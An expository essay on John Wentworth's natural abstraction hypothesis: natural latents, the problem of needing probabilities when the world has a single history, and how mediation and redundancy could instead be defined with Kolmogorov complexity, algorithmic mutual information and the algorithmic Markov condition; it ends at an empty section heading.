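# Natural abstraction without probabilities: redundancy and summaries defined by Kolmogorov complexity

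## Natural abstraction, the probabilities it uses, and the shortest program

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that the structure of the world leads many different agents to roughly the same high-level summaries of it. For example, a complete description of a litre of air would list a position and a velocity for each of more than 10²² molecules. People who work with gases keep a few numbers instead, such as temperature and pressure, and these are enough to predict nearly everything they want to know about the air a minute later or a metre away. Collisions scramble the rest of the detail, so according to the hypothesis, any agent that had to predict gases with a limited memory would end up keeping about the same numbers.

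An astronomer predicting the sun's path treats the other stars as points, because at that range the arrangement of matter inside a star has almost no effect beyond its total mass and centre of mass. The essay *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* draws the general lesson that abstracting means keeping the information relevant to things far away and discarding the rest.

The hypothesis comes from John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he split it into three parts: many kinds of agent in our world converge on roughly the same abstractions, these are mostly the ones humans use, and they mostly come from information that stays relevant at a distance. He argues for it partly from how quickly children learn words. There are so many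 conceivable rules for sorting images into apples and non-apples that learning the right one by elimination would take about 2 to the power of a million labelled examples, by his rough count, yet babies need only one or two. Something must therefore have ruled out most of the alternatives before a baby hears the word "apple", and Wentworth guesses that it was the world itself.

Not everyone accepts this. *Natural Abstractions*, a long review of Wentworth's programme, separates the broad claim that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions from the particular mathematics he proposes for it, and criticises the progress so far. The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* rejects natural abstraction outright and cites a similar earlier post, which holds that natural abstractions depend on the observer. Much of the disagreement is about which parts of the mathematics come from the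 world and which come from whoever is doing the modelling.

### Natural latents

The mathematics uses Claude Shannon's information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy H(X) of a random variable X is the average number of bits needed to specify its value. H(Y|X) is the average number still needed to specify Y once X is known. The mutual information I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y) is the number of bits each variable provides about the other, and I(X;Y|Λ) is the same quantity for someone who already knows a third variable Λ.

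Take two observables, X₁ and X₂, which might be the detailed states of two well-separated chunks of a gas. A latent variable is something a model adds in order to explain what it observes. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent Λ natural over X₁ and X₂ when it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** I(X₁;X₂|Λ) ≈ 0. Given the summary, the observables share no further information.
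- **Redundancy:** H(Λ|X₁) ≈ 0 and H(Λ|X₂) ≈ 0. Either observable on its own is enough to recover the summary.

For a gas at equilibrium, temperature meets both conditions. Each chunk is large enough to estimate the temperature well, and once the temperature is known, the molecules in one chunk give no further information about the molecules in the other.

Suppose X₁ consists of ten random bits S followed by five random bits A, and X₂ consists of the same ten bits S followed by five fresh random bits B. The two observables share 10 bits of information. If Λ is S, mediation and redundancy both hold exactly. If Λ is S together with A, mediation still holds, but X₂ gives no information about the five bits of A, so H(Λ|X₂) = 5 and redundancy fails. If Λ is only the first six bits of S, redundancy holds because either observable determines Λ, but mediation fails because Λ leaves out four of the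 shared bits. Mediation requires a summary to contain enough information to account for what the observables share, redundancy limits it to information that can be recovered from each observable alone, and a natural latent satisfies both conditions.

Such a summary does not always exist. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only when some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂ and the two observables are independent given that shared value. They expect the interesting cases in practice to be approximate.

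### What the translation theorem proves

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, predict the same observables equally well and would accept the same bets, but have different internal models. In the example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice thinks of a list of numbers as rolls of one biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a large neural network. This agreement alone doesn't guarantee that Alice's notion of "the bias" corresponds to anything in Bob's model.

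Wentworth and Lorell prove that it does if Alice's latent is natural. They assume that the two agents assign the same probabilities to the observables and that Bob's latent satisfies mediation. Then the value of Bob's latent determines the value of Alice's. If Bob's latent is natural too, each determines the other, so the two latents carry the same information.

In the exact case, redundancy means that Alice's latent is a function of X₁ alone and also a function of X₂ alone. Any uncertainty about it that remained after learning Bob's latent would therefore be information that X₁ and X₂ still shared. But Bob's latent mediates, so X₁ and X₂ share no information once it is known, and no uncertainty about Alice's latent can remain.

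Conversely, under these assumptions, only natural latents come with the guarantee. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, since once X₁ is known it can share nothing more with X₂, and he can equally use X₂. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's whatever he picks, it must therefore be a function of each observable separately, which is the redundancy condition.

The theorem also holds approximately. If mediation fails by at most ε bits and redundancy by at most δ bits, the uncertainty about the redundant variable given the mediating one is at most ε + 2δ bits. Wentworth and Lorell give an example in which Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes the median result (in effect, whether heads or tails came up more often), and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, so ε is 0. The median of the first batch can nearly always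 be recovered from the second, and the exceptions occur when the coin is close to fair. The average remaining uncertainty, δ, is 0.058 bits, so the uncertainty about the median given the bias is at most about 0.12 bits.

The 0.058 figure assumes that Carol's beliefs about the bias are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If she had been certain that the coin was fair, neither batch would have given her any information about the other, and the leftover uncertainty would have been close to a full bit. If she had been certain that the coin lands heads nine times in ten, it would have been practically zero. The coin could have produced the same 2,000 flips in all three cases. How close the median comes to passing the redundancy test therefore depends on Carol's distribution as well as on the coin. The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on a distribution, but doesn't specify where that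 distribution comes from.

### One history and no distribution

If physics is deterministic and the world happens only once, there is one initial state and one history, and each of the two chunks of gas is in one particular state at noon. The laws of motion determine how the initial state evolves, but not how probable that state was.

The definition becomes trivial if we try to avoid choosing probabilities by recording only what happened, which means giving the actual history probability 1 and everything else probability 0 (a point mass). A variable with only one possible value has zero entropy, so H(X₁), H(X₂) and their mutual information are all zero. Mediation then holds for any Λ, because there is no shared information to explain. Redundancy holds for any Λ computed from the history, because that Λ also has only one possible value. The temperature of the gas therefore qualifies as a latent,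 but so do the third decimal of one molecule's speed and an empty string. The translation theorem still holds but is useless, since all these latents are constants, and constants are always functions of one another.

In the toy case, if we fix the fifteen digits of X₁ and the fifteen digits of X₂ at the values they actually took, the two have zero mutual information under the point mass, even though both strings still begin with the same ten digits. Shannon's quantities can measure this overlap only if the distribution includes other values the digits could have taken.

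Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, holds the many-worlds view of quantum mechanics, on which physics is deterministic. He asked Wentworth why anything inside such a universe should be uncertain. Wentworth began his answer with chaos. When hard balls bounce around a table, each collision roughly doubles any error in a ball's angle, so a small initial uncertainty soon becomes complete uncertainty about where the balls are. The initial uncertainty comes from the observer's instruments, since a ruler's lines are only so close together and an eye cannot detect a nanometre's difference in a ball's position.

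Filan then objected that in many-worlds physics two different states never evolve into the same state, so no information disappears. Wentworth agreed, but said that information is lost in observation, because many states of the table produce the same observation in the person looking at it. The observer is also part of the world, and the states of the more than 10²⁷ atoms in a human body cannot encode both themselves and the state of everything else, "unless there's some extremely simple structure in all the rest of the universe". To measure how much a person knows about the balls, Wentworth suggested computing the mutual information between their guesses and somebody else's nanometre-precise measurements.

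This seems right as an account of why people need probabilities. It also partly explains why different people so often reach the same ones, since chaotic motion tends to erase the differences between smooth distributions over initial conditions. But it makes the distribution a property of the observer. Someone with a more precise ruler has a different distribution, and an observer who knew the initial state exactly would have a point mass, which would stay a point mass under deterministic motion. Comparing guesses with measurements yields a mutual information only over many tables or many trials, and the history of the whole world is a single trial. If the world alone is supposed to determine which summaries are natural, it is awkward for the definition to depend on how precisely someone can measure.

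Wentworth also acknowledged that his formulation relies entirely on probabilistic independence and handles mathematical concepts badly. A group in algebra seems as natural an abstraction as any, but it is hard to say which random variables it would summarise. He thought a fix would probably come from category theory.

Filan also suggested that thermodynamics gives the universe a low-entropy initial state, and he asked whether this meant a state that is easy to encode. The conversation moved on, but "easy to encode" can describe a single state without reference to a set of alternatives.

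### Measuring one object by its shortest description

Andrei Kolmogorov had earlier made a similar complaint about Shannon's theory. In *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information* (1968, first published in Russian in 1965), he accepted the use of probabilities for a stream of congratulatory telegrams, where there are many messages and their frequencies are stable. He then asked what it could mean to measure the information in *War and Peace*. One would have to either place the novel in a set of possible novels and postulate a probability distribution over the set, or pretend that its scenes form a random sequence whose connections die out after a few pages. Shen (2014), in *Algorithmic information theory*, shows the problem with using only an author's actual novels as the set. Dostoevsky wrote at most 16 novels, and picking one item out of 16 takes four bits, so *The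 Brothers Karamazov* would contain at most four bits of information.

Kolmogorov was interested in the information that one individual object conveys about another. His example was a map, which contains a good deal of information about a region of the earth's surface, although the fine structure of its paper and ink is unrelated to the fine structure of the ground. The example is similar to the astronomer's stars, and it doesn't use a probability distribution over maps.

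Kolmogorov proposed measuring an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* explains that the encoding in Kolmogorov's theory depends only on the object itself, whereas in Shannon's it depends on the characteristics of a known random source. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) give the full definition in *Algorithmic Information Theory*.

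Objects and programs are both binary strings, which are finite sequences of 0s and 1s. A machine reads a program, runs it, and may print a string and halt. A machine is universal if it can imitate every other machine when given a suitable description of it. Any ordinary programming language amounts to a universal machine if the computer has unlimited memory. We fix one universal machine and call it the reference machine.

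Its programs must be self-delimiting, which means that the machine can determine from the program itself where the program ends. No complete program is then the beginning of a longer one, so the machine can separate two programs written one after the other without a marker between them. Making a string self-delimiting takes extra bits. A crude way to do this for an n-bit string is to put n ones and a zero in front of it, which takes 2n + 1 bits in total. A shorter way is to encode the string's length in that crude form and then give the string itself, which takes about n + 2 log n + 1 bits (logarithms are to base 2).

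The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that makes the reference machine print x and halt. Changing the reference machine changes K(x) by at most a constant that depends on the two machines and not on x.

A short loop can print a million-bit string that alternates 0 and 1 by printing "01" half a million times. The loop has a fixed size, and the number half a million takes fewer than 30 bits in self-delimiting form, so the string's complexity is far smaller than its length. A second string of the same length records a million tosses of a fair coin. A program can always quote this string in full, so its complexity is at most about 1,000,041 bits plus a small constant for the instruction to print. Its complexity is very unlikely to be much lower, because there are few short programs. Fewer than 2^(n−k) programs are shorter than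 n − k bits, and each prints at most one string, but there are 2^n strings of length n. So fewer than one in 2^k of those strings has a complexity below n − k. With k = 20, the chance that the coin produces a string of complexity below 999,980 is less than one in a million.

A string whose complexity is about its own length is called incompressible, or algorithmically random. Shen notes that no sharp line separates these strings from the rest, because the gap between length and complexity is a matter of degree. Long strings can differ greatly in this gap even when their probabilities are the same. A fair coin produces the alternating string of a million bits with probability 2 to the power of −1,000,000, the same as for any incompressible string of that length. A point mass on either string gives it probability 1 and has entropy zero. But the shortest program for the alternating string is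 nearly a million bits shorter than the shortest program for the incompressible one, however the strings were produced. Complexity applies equally well to mathematical objects. The first million binary digits of π look like coin tosses, but a short program computes them, so their complexity is small.

The conditional complexity K(x|y) measures how much one string helps to describe another. It is the length of the shortest program that prints x when the machine receives y as input. Let x be the record of a million coin tosses and y its negative, with every 0 turned into a 1 and every 1 into a 0. Each has a complexity of about a million bits, yet K(x|y) is a small constant, because a program only has to flip the bits back. If y instead records a million separate tosses, it almost certainly doesn't help, and K(x|y) stays near a million. Kolmogorov thought it meaningless to ask how much information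 the sequence 0110 gives about the sequence 1100, because the unavoidable constants are too large compared with such short strings. The toy case with ten common digits is therefore too small for this theory. If there were a million common digits instead, program lengths could measure the overlap as the saving from describing the two strings together (their algorithmic mutual information), again without a distribution.

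One way to try to remove probabilities from the definition of a natural latent is to replace Shannon entropy, H, with Kolmogorov complexity, K, throughout. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* attempts something similar, with versions of mediation and redundancy for strings. Can we define mediation and redundancy for individual strings this way and still prove that different agents' summaries translate into one another? If so, does this eliminate the observer's choice of a distribution, or is that choice now hidden in how the world is encoded as a string, which machine is used to measure program length, and how much computation is available to the observer?

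## Shared information and conditional independence between individual objects

The algorithmic mutual information of two strings x and y is

I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y),

where K(x,y) is the length of the shortest program that prints both strings and marks where one ends and the other begins. The formula has the same shape as Shannon's, and I(x:y) is the saving, in bits, from describing the two strings together.

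Let S be a record of 200,000 coin tosses, and let A and B be separate records of 800,000 tosses each. The string x is S followed by A, and y is S followed by B. Both are a million bits long and almost certainly incompressible, so K(x) and K(y) are each about 1,000,000. A program that prints both strings has to contain S only once, so it can be about 1,800,000 bits long. A much shorter program is very unlikely to exist, because the pair contains the results of 1,800,000 separate tosses. I(x:y) is therefore about 200,000 bits, the length of S.

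The block doesn't have to be in the same place in both strings. If it starts at an arbitrary point in each, the program must also specify the two positions, which takes about 30 bits each. Encryption makes little difference either. Suppose y contains S encrypted with a 256-bit key. The joint program can include the key and the encryption method, so the two strings still share nearly 200,000 bits. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, use encryption to show that this measure captures similarity that ordinary statistics can miss. If the cipher is as secure as cryptographers believe some are, no efficient statistical test would find any resemblance between the encrypted text and the original.

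Two long strings can also be identical and still share little information. In another of their examples, two people are asked to write down 1,000 binary digits, and both write the beginning of π in binary. The match isn't strong evidence that they communicated, because they could easily have had the same idea independently. The mutual information of a string with itself is K(x), which is small here. In general, I(x:y) can't exceed the smaller of K(x) and K(y) by more than a constant. For natural abstraction, this means that two systems share almost no information just because both embody a simple mathematical fact, since a short program can generate the fact without any input.

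Algorithmic mutual information is also never negative by more than a constant, because a program for both objects can always consist of their two separate programs, one after the other. Shannon's mutual information is non-negative on average, but *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* points out that a particular outcome can give negative information. Suppose a machine has a loose part one day in ten. Its light comes on half the time on those days and always on other days. An observer who knows this starts the day with about 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the light. Learning that the part is loose raises the uncertainty to 1 bit, so the observer gains about −0.71 bits of information.

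### The chain rule, and why it needs a shortest program

Shannon's chain rule is H(X,Y) = H(X) + H(Y|X). The version for strings is

K(x,y) = K(x) + K(y|x*), up to a constant,

where x* is a shortest program for x. One half of this is easy. To print both strings, a program can start with x*, run it to get x, and then use x* as input to a shortest program for y. So K(x,y) is at most K(x) + K(y|x*) plus a constant.

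The other half takes more work, because some joint program might be shorter than this two-step procedure. To rule that out, we give each pair of strings the weight 2^(−K(x,y)), then fix x and add up the weights over every y. The total is at most a constant times 2^(−K(x)), since otherwise the combined weight would yield a program for x shorter than the shortest one. Given K(x), we can therefore multiply these weights by 2^(K(x)) to get weights for the y's that add up to at most a constant. Such weights correspond to a self-delimiting code, in which a string of weight 2^(−k) has a codeword of about k bits. The codeword for y has about K(x,y) − K(x) bits, so K(y|x*) can't be much larger than that.

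The pair can be taken in either order, so K(x) + K(y|x*) equals K(y) + K(x|y*) up to a constant. After rearranging, this becomes

I(x:y) = K(y) − K(y|x*) = K(x) − K(x|y*), up to a constant.

This is the symmetry of information: x shortens the description of y by as much as y shortens the description of x. In the example with the common block, each string shortens the description of the other from 1,000,000 bits to 800,000. The corresponding fact in Shannon's theory is a simple rearrangement of averages, in which differences between individual outcomes cancel. Nothing cancels for a single pair of strings, and *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* calls it "truly remarkable" that the rule still holds. It holds even where one direction is much harder to compute than the other. Multiplying two large primes is quick and recovering them from the product is slow, but a short program can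 do either, and program length ignores running time. (The symmetry breaks down if programs have to finish within a time limit.)

The argument above used K(x), which no program can compute from x in general. It can be computed from x*, the shortest program for x, because K(x) is the length of x*. Conversely, anyone who has x and K(x) can recover x* by running all programs of length K(x) in parallel until one prints x. So x* contains the same information as x together with K(x).

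For an incompressible million-bit string, the extra number K(x) has about 20 binary digits, so supplying it in self-delimiting form takes at most about 30 bits. The chain rule therefore still holds if we condition on x instead of x*, but with an error that can grow like the logarithm of the string's length. A better proof could not remove this error. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* notes that for some strings of length n, K(x*|x) is as large as log n − log log n, up to an additive constant, which is about 16 bits for a million-bit string.

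We call such errors slack, whether they are constant or logarithmic. Sixteen bits of slack are negligible beside 200,000 shared bits, but they could outnumber the bits in a summary that is only a few bits long. If we allow logarithmic slack, every linear inequality between entropies that holds for all random variables also holds for the Kolmogorov complexities of all strings, and the converse is true. A proof in Shannon's theory that uses only such inequalities therefore carries over to individual strings.

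One quantity that carries over is conditional mutual information:

I(x:y|z) = K(x|z) + K(y|z) − K(x,y|z).

Janzing and Schölkopf call x and y conditionally independent given z when I(x:y|z) is approximately zero, which means that someone who already has z saves almost nothing by describing x and y together instead of separately. This is the string version of mediation. In the example, if z is the block S, describing x or y alone takes another 800,000 bits and describing both takes 1,600,000, so I(x:y|z) is about zero. If z is only the first 120,000 bits of S, describing x or y alone takes 880,000 bits and describing both takes 1,680,000, so x and y still share 80,000 bits that are not in z.

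### When Shannon's quantities and program lengths agree

If a random source produces strings, we can compare the average complexity of its output with its entropy. Let f be a probability distribution over strings, and suppose that some program computes its values. K(f) is the length of the shortest such program. The main result in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* is then

0 ≤ Σ f(x)K(x) − H(X) ≤ K(f) + c,

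where c is a constant that depends only on the reference machine. The lower bound holds because shortest programs form a self-delimiting code, and the average length of such a code can't be below the entropy. The upper bound holds because a program can include a description of f, at a cost of K(f) bits, and then identify x by a codeword tailored to f, which takes about log 1/f(x) bits.

For a simple source, the entropy and the average Kolmogorov complexity are nearly equal. A million tosses of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten have an entropy of about 469,000 bits. Describing this source takes little more than the numbers 0.9 and one million, so the average complexity of the sequence of tosses exceeds the entropy by at most a few dozen bits, plus a constant.

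The bound for mutual information is looser:

I(X;Y) − K(f) − c ≤ Σ f(x,y) I(x:y) ≤ I(X;Y) + 2K(f) + c.

Here f is the joint distribution of the two strings. The average algorithmic mutual information is close to the Shannon mutual information when f is simple and the strings share a lot of information, but it can be much higher or lower when f is complicated.

The distribution f that puts probability 1 on a single history, here the pair of million-bit strings with the common block, is an extreme case. Shannon's mutual information is then zero, while I(x:y) is 200,000 bits. This is consistent with the theorem because a program that computes f can be used to find the pair, so K(f) is about 1,800,000 bits. The upper bound then allows the average to be as high as about 3,600,000 bits. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect the two theories to agree about a world that happens once.

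Janzing and Schölkopf describe a less extreme case that explains the difference better. Suppose each of 1,000 coins in a row is biased nine to one, some towards heads and some towards tails, in a pattern that no short rule describes. We toss the whole row 100 times in the morning and 100 times in the afternoon. For an observer who knows which way each coin is biased, the two records are independent and their mutual information is zero. But the pattern can be worked out from either record, and a program that prints both records has to specify the pattern only once, so I(x:y) is about 1,000 bits.

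The disagreement disappears if we supply the distribution f as an input to every program. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* shows that I(X;Y) then equals the average of I(x:y|f) up to a constant, even if no program can compute f. So Shannon's quantity excludes shared information that the observer's distribution already contains, while the algorithmic quantity includes it. An observer who considered all patterns of biases equally likely would also find about 1,000 bits of Shannon information shared between morning and afternoon.

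The error can also go the other way. Suppose a code book assigns a random 1,000-bit codeword to every 1,000-bit message, with no codeword used twice. For someone whose distribution incorporates the book, a message and its codeword share 1,000 bits. But the book has 2^1000 entries and no short description, so for a typical pair no short program computes one string from the other, and I(x:y) is close to zero. Janzing and Schölkopf point out that, in general, describing a statistical dependence may take more bits than using it saves. It seems reasonable for a theory of natural abstraction to exclude such a dependence, since an agent with limited memory couldn't exploit it.

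### Information that passes through intermediaries

Abstraction was introduced above as the information that remains relevant far away, so it matters what happens to shared information when one object influences another through a series of steps. Shannon's data-processing inequality states that no processing of Y can increase its mutual information with X. For strings, if g and h are computable functions that always return a result, then

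I(g(x):h(y)) ≤ I(x:y) + K(g) + K(h) + c.

The inequality includes the lengths K(g) and K(h) because a function can itself contain information. For example, h could ignore its input and print 1,000 bits of x that were copied into its program. The inequality implies that a function can add mutual information only up to about its own length, so a rule 1,000 bits long can add at most about 1,000 bits. A process that tosses coins can also add d bits by luck, but the probability of this is at most a constant times 2 to the power −d.

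If a map is drawn from a surveyor's notes and then photocopied, the photocopy can't contain noticeably more information about the ground than the map did, because the photocopier only follows a simple rule and adds random specks. Any small excess doesn't necessarily build up over many steps. Running the same short rule a million times is equivalent to running a single program that contains the rule and the number one million, so the total possible excess is still only a few dozen bits more than the length of the rule.

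Janzing and Schölkopf also prove that if x and y are independent given z*, then I(x:y) is at most I(x:z), up to a constant. Since I(x:z) can't exceed K(z), a mediating string z of 50,000 bits limits what x and y can share to about 50,000 bits.

This inequality gives us only part of what the natural abstraction hypothesis needs. If two chunks of gas influence one another solely through the gas between them, the length of a full description of that gas over the relevant period limits how much information they can share. But this limit is enormous, because the description would include the motion of every molecule. The inequality doesn't imply that only a few numbers, such as temperature, carry over from one chunk to the other, or determine which numbers they would be, so both have to come from the physics.

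### The algorithmic Markov condition

Most real cases involve more than two objects, and each object depends directly on only a few others. In statistics, Bayesian networks represent this with a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. A variable's direct causes are its parents, and the joint probability of all the variables is the product of each variable's probability given its parents. Janzing and Schölkopf replace the variables with strings and the probabilities with complexities.

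Here is a graph of four strings:

- **w** is an old manuscript, an incompressible string of 1,000,000 bits.
- **x** comes from a scribe who copies the first 500,000 bits of w and adds 500,000 bits of commentary.
- **y** comes from a second scribe, who copies 500,000 bits of w starting at bit 300,001 and also adds 500,000 bits of commentary.
- **z** comes from a later scholar, who compares x and y position by position, writes 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ, and adds 100,000 bits of notes.

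Arrows run from w to x and y, and from x and y to z. We assume that no commentary or note shares any information with the rest. Both scribes copied bits 300,001 to 500,000 of the manuscript, so x and y are again incompressible million-bit strings that share a block of 200,000 bits.

The algorithmic Markov condition for this graph is

K(w,x,y,z) = K(w) + K(x|w*) + K(y|w*) + K(z|(x,y)*), up to a constant.

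The four terms are 1,000,000, 500,000, 500,000 and 100,000 bits, which add up to 2,100,000. Four separate descriptions would take about 4,100,000 bits. For any number n of strings, the condition is

K(x₁,…,xₙ) = Σ K(xⱼ|paⱼ*), up to a constant,

where paⱼ stands for the parents of xⱼ and paⱼ* for their shortest joint description. In other words, the shortest way to describe everything is to describe how each object arises from its direct causes.

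Janzing and Schölkopf prove that this factorisation is equivalent to two other conditions. One is the local Markov condition, under which each string is independent of everything it doesn't influence, given the shortest description of its parents. In the example, x and y share 200,000 bits, but given w they share none. Given x and y, the scholar's z provides no information about the 200,000 bits of the manuscript that neither scribe copied.

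The global Markov condition covers every independence that the graph implies. Under this condition, two strings are independent given a set R of other strings if every path between them is blocked, where paths can follow arrows in either direction. A string in R blocks any path that runs through it, unless two arrows on the path meet head to head there. A string where two arrows on the path do meet head to head blocks the path unless R contains that string or one of its descendants.

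The exception for meeting arrows has a large effect in the example. Given w alone, x and y are independent, but given both w and z they share about 500,000 bits, because someone who knows where the two copies differ can work out one scribe's commentary from the other's. Adding material to a summary can therefore create shared information as well as remove it, so it doesn't always bring the summary closer to mediation.

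The proof that the three conditions are equivalent uses probabilities. Janzing and Schölkopf assign each string a probability proportional to 2 to the power −K(xⱼ|paⱼ*), multiply these together as in a Bayesian network, and apply the ordinary theorem about such networks. This distribution is only a way to convert complexities into probabilities and back, and the proof doesn't require that the world draw its strings from it.

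Janzing and Schölkopf justify the condition for real objects by deriving it from a model of how objects come about. They assume that a program of constant length computes each string xⱼ from its parents and a noise string nⱼ. They also assume that the noise strings are jointly independent, so that none of them shares information with the others taken together. In the example, the noise strings are the original manuscript, the two commentaries and the scholar's notes.

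The derivation adds the noise strings to the graph, each with an arrow to the object it helps to produce. In this larger graph, the parents of each xⱼ determine it, so given those parents, it shares no further information with any other string. Each noise string has no parents and is independent of everything it doesn't influence, because a short program can compute all of that from the other noise strings. The larger graph therefore satisfies the local Markov condition and, by the equivalence, the global one. In the larger graph, the parents xⱼ had in the original graph block every path between it and the other objects it doesn't influence, which gives the local condition for the original graph.

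The argument depends heavily on the independence of the noise, which here is an assumption about particular strings, which are either jointly compressible or not, rather than about a probability distribution as in the statistical version. The mechanisms must also be independent, because if the same complicated rule produced two of the objects, they would share information that the graph doesn't account for. Janzing and Schölkopf would then add another causal link to explain the similarity. They acknowledge that justifying the independence of mechanisms by the causal principle they are deriving would be circular, and they treat that independence as a first principle.

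The condition also can't always determine which way the arrows point. Marx and Vreeken (2021), in *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect*, trace this to the symmetry of information. The factorisation is K(x) + K(y|x*) if x causes y and K(y) + K(x|y*) if y causes x, but the two sums are equal up to a constant. Similarly, I(x:y|w*) ≈ 0 holds whether w is a common cause of x and y or an intermediate step between them. This limitation is serious for causal inference but seems less so for natural abstraction, where mediation requires only that the summary account for what the observables share, whatever its causal role.

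### How far the theory is free of probability

In their conclusions, Janzing and Schölkopf claim that algorithmic information theory replaces statistical causal inference with "a probability-free formulation". Their best argument for this concerns two long, identical strings. If each pair of corresponding digits is a separate draw from one joint distribution, we can show statistically that the strings are dependent. But if each whole string is a single observation, we can't, since the underlying distribution could be a point mass on the pair. With the algorithmic theory, we can infer a connection in both cases, provided that the string is complex enough for the coincidence to need explaining. The same reasoning applies to a world with a single history.

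An equation that holds up to a constant is meaningful for a sequence of ever longer strings, but for three particular strings someone must decide how many shared bits count as approximately zero. Janzing and Schölkopf decline to fix a threshold and compare such a threshold to the arbitrary cut-off in a statistical test.

They also conclude that causal claims depend on background information. The genomes x and y of two unrelated people share a great many bits because both people are human. To find out whether two people are more closely related than that, we condition on a string h that describes what human genomes have in common, and check whether I(x:y|h) is still large. A biologist comparing species would leave h out. Neither answer is wrong. The investigator chooses h, much as they would choose a distribution in a probabilistic approach, but this theory has a default, which is to condition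 on nothing.

Janzing and Schölkopf rely on probabilities more plainly in practice, where they compare probability distributions to decide between two directions of causation. They add the postulate that the shortest description of a joint distribution consists of separate descriptions of each variable's distribution given its causes. Suppose a switch with two positions shifts the average of some measured quantity, whose distribution therefore has two humps. The distribution of the switch and its effect on the measurement have nothing in common. In the opposite direction, from measurement to switch, the distribution of the measurement and the rule for inferring the switch from it both depend on where the humps are, so their descriptions share information, which counts against that direction.

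We can't apply the theory directly, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. Finding a short program that turns x into y doesn't show that x and y share much information, since y might have a short description we overlooked. If we find no such program, one might still exist. Janzing and Schölkopf therefore suggest decidable substitutes.

One substitute is based on symmetry. Suppose one distribution over 120 positions has four sharp peaks, and another has four blurred peaks in the same places. A simple random walk, which follows the same rule at every position, turns the sharp peaks into the blurred ones. A random process that sharpened them again would need the four positions built into it, which takes about 23 bits if the positions are arbitrary. The decidable rule is to prefer the causal direction in which the same process can apply everywhere. For continuous quantities, no process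 that treats all positions alike can increase Fisher information, a standard measure of how sharply a distribution varies. The sharper distribution is therefore the better candidate for the cause.

Another substitute is the minimum description length principle, which replaces the set of all programs with a limited class of models. It selects the model that minimizes the total length of the model and the data described with its help. Practical methods compare this total for the two causal directions, whereas the postulate compares only the complexities of the true distributions. Marx and Vreeken relate the two comparisons by showing that, on average, the ideal two-part description is longer than the postulate's by the joint entropy of the data, which is the same in both directions and so cancels.

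### Other measures, and more than two strings

Compression software offers a more direct replacement for Kolmogorov complexity. *Causal Markov condition for submodular information measures* (Steudel, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2010) shows that most of the theory still holds after such a replacement. The paper allows any measure of information that is zero for an empty collection of objects, never decreases when the collection grows, and is submodular. Submodular means that the information in two collections, measured separately and added together, is at least the information in their union plus the information in their overlap. Shannon entropy has these properties exactly, and Kolmogorov complexity has them up to a logarithmic error. For any such measure, the three forms of the Markov condition remain equivalent. The condition again follows from independent noise, as long as an object adds no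 information to its parents and noise taken together.

Whether that last requirement holds depends on the measure. A Lempel–Ziv compressor, for instance, replaces a repeated sequence with a pointer to an earlier occurrence. It would detect a block copied from one string to another, but would treat a copy with every bit flipped as new information. Steudel and colleagues therefore call the choice of measure "the essential prior decision", which requires knowledge of the field. They tried compression-based measures on segments of English text, for which copying is a plausible mechanism. Kolmogorov complexity avoids this decision because it covers every computable mechanism, but that generality makes it uncomputable.

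With three or more strings, even the meaning of "shared information" becomes uncertain. In Shannon's theory, people often draw entropies as overlapping circles, with mutual information as the overlap of two. Lang, Baudot and colleagues (2022), in *Information Decomposition Diagrams Applied beyond Shannon Entropy*, prove that such diagrams are valid for any quantity that obeys a suitable chain rule, including Kolmogorov complexity conditioned on shortest programs. They also extend the link between the two theories to any number of circles, showing that the Kolmogorov overlaps are on average close to the Shannon ones. For well-behaved sources, the difference per bit vanishes as the strings get longer.

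The overlap of three circles is I(x:y:z) = I(x:y) − I(x:y|z). For the manuscript and its two copies, it is 200,000 − 0 = 200,000 bits, the length of the passage that appears in all three. But the overlap can also be negative, so it doesn't always measure the information that three objects have in common. If x and y are separate records of a million coin tosses and z marks the positions where they differ, then x and y share nothing, but given z, each determines the other. The overlap is then about −1,000,000 bits.

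In *Abstract Markov Random Fields*, Lang, de Mulatier and colleagues (2026) characterise undirected dependence networks by which regions of the diagram are empty. Their results cover a broad class of information measures, but they write that for Kolmogorov complexity the precise meaning of the higher-order terms is "not yet clear". They also leave open whether their characterisation extends to independence defined by K, because their proof relies on a form of conditioning that isn't available there.

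For two strings, the overlap I(x:y) is never significantly negative, but it is only a number. In the example with the common block, the string S has that length, and a short program can extract it from either x or y. Such a string is called common information, and the definition of I(x:y) doesn't guarantee that one exists in general.

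## Redundancy: when shared information can be written down as a string

Redundancy requires a string z that one short program can compute from x alone and another from y alone, so K(z|x) and K(z|y) are both about zero. The common information of x and y is the longest such string or its length, depending on usage. Romashchenko and Zimand (2017), in *An operational characterization of mutual information in algorithmic information theory*, let each program be up to some fixed multiple of log n long, where n is the length of x and y.

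Common information doesn't always match mutual information. Two strings can share 1,000 bits without having a 1,000-bit string in common. Péter Gács and János Körner showed this in 1973 by probabilistic methods, though they worked mainly in Shannon's theory and only sketched a version for strings. *On common information* (Muchnik, 1998) gives a simpler proof that uses only program lengths. It attributes the question to Muchnik's father, who asked whether common information can always be "materialized" as a word. *Pairs of Words with Nonmaterializable Mutual Information* (Romashchenko, 2000) gives another way to construct counterexamples. *Upper semi-lattice of binary strings*, by Chernov, Muchnik and colleagues, supplies a precise definition and a set of examples from finite geometry.

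### When extraction works

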